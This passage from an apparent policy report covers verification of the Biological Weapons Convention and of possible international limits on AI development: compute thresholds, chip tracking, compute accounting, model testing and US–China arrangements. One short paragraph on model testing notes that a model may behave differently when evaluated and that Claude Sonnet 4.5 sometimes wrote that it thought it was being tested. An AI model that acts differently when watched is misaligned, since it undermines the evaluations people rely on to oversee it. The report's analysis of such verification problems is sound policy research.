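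Supporters, including most of Europe, replied that the protocol would be worth having even if some cheating went undetected. Random visits would force a cheating government either to keep its cover story consistent across buildings, records and staff, or to pay for a separate secret plant. Hosts could protect their secrets by covering equipment and refusing to give samples. European countries with large drug companies were willing to accept these visits, and American chemical companies already accepted similar ones.

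Two months after the rejection, The New York Times revealed an American experiment that supported Mahley's first point. Pentagon staff had built a small germ plant in Nevada from parts bought on the open market, to see whether anyone would notice. They made only harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium, and their purchases raised no alarm. But critics suspected that the United States had opposed visits partly to keep projects like this one secret.

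Mahley was right that the protocol could not have verified compliance the way the IAEA verifies a stock of uranium. The supporters' answers also undermined each other, because the more a host could cover up, the less a visitor would learn. Even so, a modest chance of exposing a violation would have been better than none, and the risk to trade secrets looks manageable, since many other drug-making countries accepted it.

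Because the group could act only by consensus, the American decision ended the talks, which had lasted seven years by Responsible Statecraft's count. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and a different voting rule would have let them.

### Visits between Russia and the West

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already tried inspecting each other while the diplomats were talking. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the secret weapons work inside Biopreparat. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four of its institutes.

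The Soviet hosts had cleaned laboratories and prepared cover stories. But at Vector, an institute in Siberia, a staff member told the British inspector David Kelly that they worked with smallpox virus, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. Senior managers quickly denied it. The inspectors had learned more from one unrehearsed conversation than from the official tour, which suggests how much an inspection can depend on talking to junior staff.

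After President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to open their non-military biological sites to each other. Western teams visited more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, they found reinforced bunkers and equipment for growing viruses in eggs on a scale that was hard to explain as animal vaccine production. The buildings and equipment suggested that the plant was designed to make weapons in wartime, but could not show whether Russia still intended to use it that way.

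Russian teams then visited sites in Britain and the United States, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One was in Indiana, where the US Army had built a biological weapons factory during the Second World War. The Russians treated the old factory as suspicious, and Pfizer's unhappy experience of hosting them seems to have made the American drug industry more opposed to the protocol.

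Visits to military laboratories were supposed to come next, but the three governments never agreed on rules for them. Russia wanted equal access to Western military sites, including some abroad, and the United States and Britain would not accept its terms. Neither Western government pressed hard, partly because they needed Yeltsin's help in dismantling nuclear missiles. The process had lapsed by the mid-1990s. The visits had confirmed much about Biopreparat's purpose, but no foreign inspector had entered the military institute at Sergiyev Posad. The US State Department still cites the institute's renovation as grounds for suspicion.

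### UN inspectors in Iraq

Iraq could not bargain over access in this way, because the Security Council imposed inspections on it after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go anywhere, question anyone and fly its own surveillance aircraft. It still needed four years to expose the biological weapons programme.

Iraq at first admitted only to a little defensive research. Inspectors visited Al Hakam in 1991 and doubted that it made animal feed, since its buildings were unusually far apart and well guarded for a feed plant. But the equipment could have made feed, and they found nothing there that proved otherwise.

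The breakthrough came when foreign suppliers gave UNSCOM records of Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. In 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. Iraqi officials said that they had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed some of it in 1991. This was hard to believe, partly because the medium had come in large drums. Hospitals buy it in small packages because it spoils after opening.

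In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Inspectors had already proved Iraq's cover story false, but Iraq admitted filling bombs and warheads only after Kamel fled, because it feared what he would reveal. It also led inspectors to crates of documents at a chicken farm. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

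Inspectors were much less successful at showing that the programme was over. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. UNSCOM dug up bomb fragments and tested soil where this had supposedly happened, but it could not work out how much Iraq had destroyed. In 2003, the same missing growth medium that had exposed the programme became a reason to fear that Iraq still had anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its anthrax in 1991 and 1992.

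The accounting worked because Iraq imported nearly all its supplies and had hardly any biotechnology industry. In a country whose drug companies buy thousands of tonnes of nutrients every year, 17 missing tonnes would not stand out. Few governments would voluntarily accept UNSCOM's powers, so what determined inspectors achieved in Iraq's favourable conditions does not show what an ordinary treaty could achieve.

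### The talks that began in 2022

In December 2022 members agreed to put verification back on the agenda and created a Working Group with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group covers seven topics, including declarations, national laws, help for countries under attack, and compliance. It is also designing two permanent mechanisms. One would have experts review new science and advise members, and the other would help countries obtain equipment and training for peaceful biology.

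NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made the clearest progress in August 2026 on the science mechanism, agreeing, for example, that it should report to members every year. The cooperation mechanism has caused more trouble. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over its trust fund, in which only the United States objected to letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, contribute.

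A much older argument over trade underlies the cooperation mechanism. Article III forbids members to help anyone obtain biological weapons, while Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues note that each country decides for itself what Article X requires. Exporting countries want to remain free to refuse a sale, and importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. In August delegates settled one paragraph on trade restrictions by repeating what earlier conferences had said, which left the disagreement unresolved.

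Even if the BWC Working Group fully succeeded, it would not create an inspectorate to verify compliance. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes a further working group to develop verification measures. That group would consider visits, compulsory declarations, investigations and a possible new organisation, and would report to the members' conference expected in 2032. Members disagree about whether every measure must be legally binding or some could be voluntary, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Voluntary visits could start sooner and would give inspectors practice, but a government hiding a violation would not volunteer for them.

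By the end of the August session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, according to the support unit's count reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates how close they are to success, because the unsettled passages include some of the hardest political choices and delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if they do not accept the whole report. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, compared the work to climbing the Himalaya, where "the problem is the last steps", according to a United Nations transcript.

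Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections in recent sessions. Under the consensus rule, either could block it, as could the United States. Russia has used the rule to prevent substantive annual meetings since 2022 because it objects to how observers take part.

Five days of formal negotiation remain, in a final session due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process could collapse. Some delegates have begun to discuss using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of suspected attacks, but it does not cover development or stockpiles.

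### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025, President Trump surprised these negotiators by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the verification problem, but thought the speech offered a chance to win over a government that had resisted verification since 2001.

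The proposal has produced very little so far. The United States submitted no paper on it to the Working Group's December 2025 session. A few days later, at a lunchtime event in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that he turned to verification only in his closing remarks and did not connect it with AI there. In August 2026 American delegates were questioning the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passages on verification.

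AI could search publications, shipping records and satellite images faster than human analysts, but weapons laboratories are so rare that even an accurate system could flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were secretly making weapons, and an AI system correctly flagged 90 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag 9 weapons laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. The list would be useful for choosing places to visit, but it would not show which laboratories had broken the treaty, and nobody has the right to visit them. A government could also keep its weapons work out of the records that the system searches.

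### What the substitutes can detect

Several other arrangements cover parts of the problem. None gives anyone a general right to enter a suspicious laboratory.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal about a state | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **UN Secretary-General's investigations** | Use of a weapon, if investigators reach the victims or the site | Development or stockpiling |
| **Resolution 1540** | Whether it has laws to keep weapons from private groups | Its own weapons programme |
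| **Export controls** | Attempts to buy listed equipment or microbes from participating countries | What it makes at home, or how it uses what it buys |
| **Screening of DNA orders** | Attempts to order dangerous sequences from companies that screen | DNA it makes itself, or microbes it already has |

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack, under a procedure that the General Assembly set up in 1987. He has no permanent team of inspectors, so he relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. In the best-known case, which involved chemical weapons, investigators in Syria in 2013 interviewed survivors, took samples and examined rocket remains, and confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The investigators needed Syria's permission to work there, and their mandate did not allow them to say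 who was responsible for the attack.

A biological attack would be harder to investigate because people might fall ill days later and far from where the attackers released the microbe, and doctors could mistake the first cases for a natural outbreak. Good disease monitoring would therefore help investigators as much as any legal power.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, after the exposure of A.Q. Khan's nuclear network. It requires every country to have laws that stop private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials that could help them. A committee reviews governments' reports on these laws but does not inspect laboratories, so a government could satisfy the committee while its own army made weapons.

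Export controls can also reveal what governments are trying to buy. Since 1985 the Australia Group, which now has more than 40 members, has coordinated controls on equipment, microbes and toxins that could help a weapons programme. Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, so a buyer who tries one country after another is likely to attract attention. Some of the equipment Iraq bought openly in the 1980s would now need a licence. But Russia and China are not members, and many countries can make the equipment themselves. The controls also cannot cover every item that could be misused. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that governments once considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents.

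Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences and ask customers who they are and why they want the DNA. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then released an update that caught most of the redesigned versions. Screening is most likely to stop an individual or small group with no other supplier, although an unusual run of orders might also expose a government using a front company. Screening would not detect a state that used its own machines to make DNA, because it would not need to place orders.

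## Verifying limits on AI development

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become, so nobody inspects AI development as the IAEA inspects uranium. Researchers have designed checks for agreements that governments might want later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals and notes that a single source can list up to a hundred measures. The best-developed plans concentrate on chips, which inspectors can count, but a count would not show what the chips were being used for.

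### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could limit the compute that goes into training a model, what the finished model can do, or how people use it.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Where large numbers of chips are, and how many operations went into each model | Several sites can share one training run |
| **Capabilities** | What a model can do, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Tests may miss a dangerous ability |
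| **Deployment** | Where every copy is running, and for whom | A single stolen copy escapes the limit |

Inspectors could notice a violation of a limit on training compute before the model was finished. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use compute as a proxy for danger, although it is only a rough one. They suggest that an ideal agreement might let developers proceed only with an approved safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. However, they think AI safety is too poorly understood to discuss such a rule in detail.

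A limit on capabilities targets what governments fear more directly, but they could confirm that a model had crossed it only once the model existed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a deployment rule that might require developers to test how much a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to address any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Baker and colleagues also warn that states could verify perfect compliance with a technical rule that did little to reduce the danger.

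### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Suppose an agreement bans training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. President Biden used this number in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the US government, in an order that President Trump revoked in 2025. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that on average, one chip running for 100 days performs:

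10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds = 3.456 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 29,000 chips. Together they would need roughly 40 to 60 megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed for the same capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

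| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same capability | Chips running for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 28,900 |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| **4** | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |

After two years, a developer could reach the original capability with 3,200 chips without breaking the rule, or use the full 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would originally have required nine times the limit. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so by the fourth year a run that reached the original capability would be too small for them.

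The rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers including several from Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At those extremes, the two-year figure would be about 1,000 or 8,800 chips. An agreement might also slow this progress, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones such as universities and ordinary businesses. Negotiators could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might verify such restrictions, but leaves open which research to restrict. An agreement would have to specify this, and the BWC's trouble with defensive research suggests that doing so would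 be hard.

Growing stocks of chips could also undermine a pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development while their compute keeps growing. The more compute a country has, the faster it could secretly reach and pass the level at which both had stopped, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and is far too precise to plan by, but cooperation plausibly does become less worthwhile as compute grows. An agreement with a fixed threshold should therefore have an early review date and probably a limit on new chips.

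### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could establish where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology.

Chips could instead report their location remotely. Servers in known places would send each chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that can resist tampering by a government's best engineers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location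 software, which a state hiding chips would be unlikely to install.

Both methods track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Scher and Thiergart think accounting for all the chips would be more reliable than listing sites, because few companies make advanced chips and several data centres can work together on one model.

This resembles the IAEA's material balance, and the opening stock would be the weak point. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 could support more than 20 of the 10²⁶ runs at once. Inspectors could count those chips only if their owners declared them or someone else revealed where they were.

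### Showing what known chips are doing

Once inspectors had located a data centre, they would need evidence that it was not training a model above the limit. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach they call compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of what its chips are used for. Inspectors check the record and calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough to exceed the limit.

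Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 1.2 million are unexplained. The 10²⁶ run needs about 69 million, so this data centre could not have done it with those alone. But 58 data centres with the same gap would have enough between them, and after two years of better algorithms, seven would be enough. Small gaps therefore matter much more if sites can share a training run, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier.

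Inspectors could check the register by rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. They would need the developer's code and data, so both governments would have to trust that the computers used for the check would not leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring a data centre's power use would reveal fewer secrets, but it would probably not be enough to identify the work if the operator was trying to mislead inspectors.

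A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions in text. An operator could give each group of 128 chips fast internal connections but allow very little data in or out of the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It is probably their most practical idea for large models. It would not prevent the training of a model small enough to train inside one group, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had changed the wiring.

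They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Its casing might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Even with all these methods, they consider this kind of limit difficult to verify.

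### Confirming that inspectors tested the real model

A limit on capabilities requires a different check, because testing a model is useless if the developer supplies a different one from the one it actually uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the code and weights were the same in the test as in everyday use. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this, but it may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

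The test must also be reliable. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of evaluation is in its early stages, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought it was being tested. Even a successful check of one model would not reveal a more capable one that the government had never declared.

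### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine several verification methods to try to make up for the weaknesses of each. States would need to verify that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each meant to verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it contributes | Readiness |
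|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The most detailed record of each chip's work | Some features exist, but they need much stronger security, and states might have to replace older chips |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| **Analog sensors** | Readings such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for the total | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems and needs trusted computers |
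| **Whistleblower programmes** | Reports from staff about any kind of violation | Ready to set up, but effectiveness is unclear |
| **Staff interviews** | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents, but some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Information the other government has not offered | Already possible, but hard for third parties to check |

The paper proposes a plausible solution to every practical problem it identifies. But it predicts that states could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. Many of the devices do not exist yet, so nobody knows how well they would withstand a serious attack. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

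The verification layers that rely on people could begin much sooner, and there is some encouraging precedent. For example, an unplanned conversation exposed smallpox work at Vector. A large AI project also employs many people who might talk. But a military project could select a small and loyal team, and a whistleblower in an authoritarian country might risk prison or worse.

The value of several layers of verification depends on whether they fail independently. If whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. But all three can depend on an insider being willing to talk. If no insider is, they could fail together, and the chance of missing a violation could be closer to one in two. Fouchier's estimate of laboratory risk had the same weakness.

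### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with fissile material works fairly well for chips, because inspectors can count them and only a few factories make the best ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START let American inspectors permanently monitor the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and inspectors could monitor a chip factory in much the same way. But TSMC, the leading chipmaker, has its main factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so even deciding who could send inspectors there would be a diplomatic problem.

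The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for the models themselves. Diverting uranium reduces a country's declared stock, which inspectors may notice, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Uranium enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. Training leaves no comparable trace in a data centre, so inspectors would depend on records made at the time. If they discovered the training late, they might be able to seize the chips but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model.

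A compute threshold for AI is also less stable than a threshold for nuclear material. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is today.

The IAEA has dealt with commercial secrecy before. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge plants agreed on a way to let inspectors enter the halls at short notice without learning too much about the machines. AI companies have more to fear, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product and can use it immediately. An agency modelled on the IAEA could probably keep good accounts of declared chips, but it would need new methods to check models without exposing them.

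### Sovereignty, espionage and hidden sites

Many governments would object to foreign inspectors in data centres that also serve their banks, hospitals and armed forces. Scher and Thiergart answer that remote location checks would not require visits and might reveal only a chip's general area. But they assume that governments strongly want an agreement, and say that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Without that political will, on-site inspections would be among the hardest checks for governments to accept, even though they are the easiest to introduce.

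Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to very large uses of compute and leave smaller users alone. This is a good approach at first, but as algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller users or miss more violations. Verification could also concentrate information and power, as Baker and colleagues recognise. Some devices could enforce rules as well as check compliance, for example by disabling a chip, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. China is already suspicious of foreign control over its chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door.

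Espionage is a more serious objection, because the access inspectors need to detect a violation could also expose code, data or weights. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides examine beforehand and that analyse the data confidentially, so inspectors would learn whether the work complied without seeing the details. This could work in principle, but the two governments would have to agree that the devices contained nothing hidden, and for now neither has much reason to trust hardware supplied by the other. Developing the devices jointly would help, and that would have to start well before an agreement.

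The objection about undeclared sites is the hardest to answer, as Iraq's hidden nuclear programme showed. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards to keep them from reaching hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers and intelligence. Tracking could work fairly well for new chips if inspectors also had access to Chinese factories. It would not find chips that had already disappeared, which would remain a danger until they wore out or became obsolete. An agreement could still reduce the risk by making a hidden project smaller, slower and more expensive, but it could not rule one out.

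### What governments have now

Several international arrangements already deal with AI. Only export controls involve checks that can produce independent evidence about the chips in another country.

| Arrangement | What it can verify about a state |
|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | Nothing; each government decides what to tell the other |
| **American chip export controls** | Where some American-designed chips went, but not how the state uses them |
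| **EU powers over general-purpose models** | Nothing directly; they apply to companies that supply models in the EU |
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Nothing, unless a government or company provides its models for testing |
| **UN scientific panel** | Nothing; it reviews evidence and has no inspectors |

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

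Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen, which was separate from the planned dialogue. On 24 November, a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the dialogue as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. Whether the dialogue took place is unconfirmed.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help both countries agree on which test results are dangerous, which any limit on capabilities would require. The exchanges would not show whether either country was testing its most capable models.

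The incident channel also needs more detail. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an incident and who would answer at each end. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggested rules on which incidents governments should report, how quickly, and what should happen if they don't. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions with Xi, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

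After the summit, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, but no easier to check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

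The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988 later carried the notifications that START required. Similarly, the AI channel might eventually carry declarations about chips or large training runs, but this would need an agreement that obliged governments to make them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

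Export controls come closer to verification, though China has not agreed to them. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American officials can ask to visit foreign buyers to check that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be, but in China they need the Chinese government's cooperation. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to AsiaOne. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

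Scher and Thiergart note that these controls keep most chips in a few countries, so inspectors under a future agreement would need the cooperation of fewer governments. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American sales records do not cover. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply.

The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the compute threshold as technology improves, and the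 worked example suggests that this will be essential. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, but not to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. In 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare their methods, which could make future inspections more reliable. The network cannot require a government or company to hand over a model.

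The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts publish a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Their assessments might help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but the panel cannot inspect data centres, and its remit excludes military AI.
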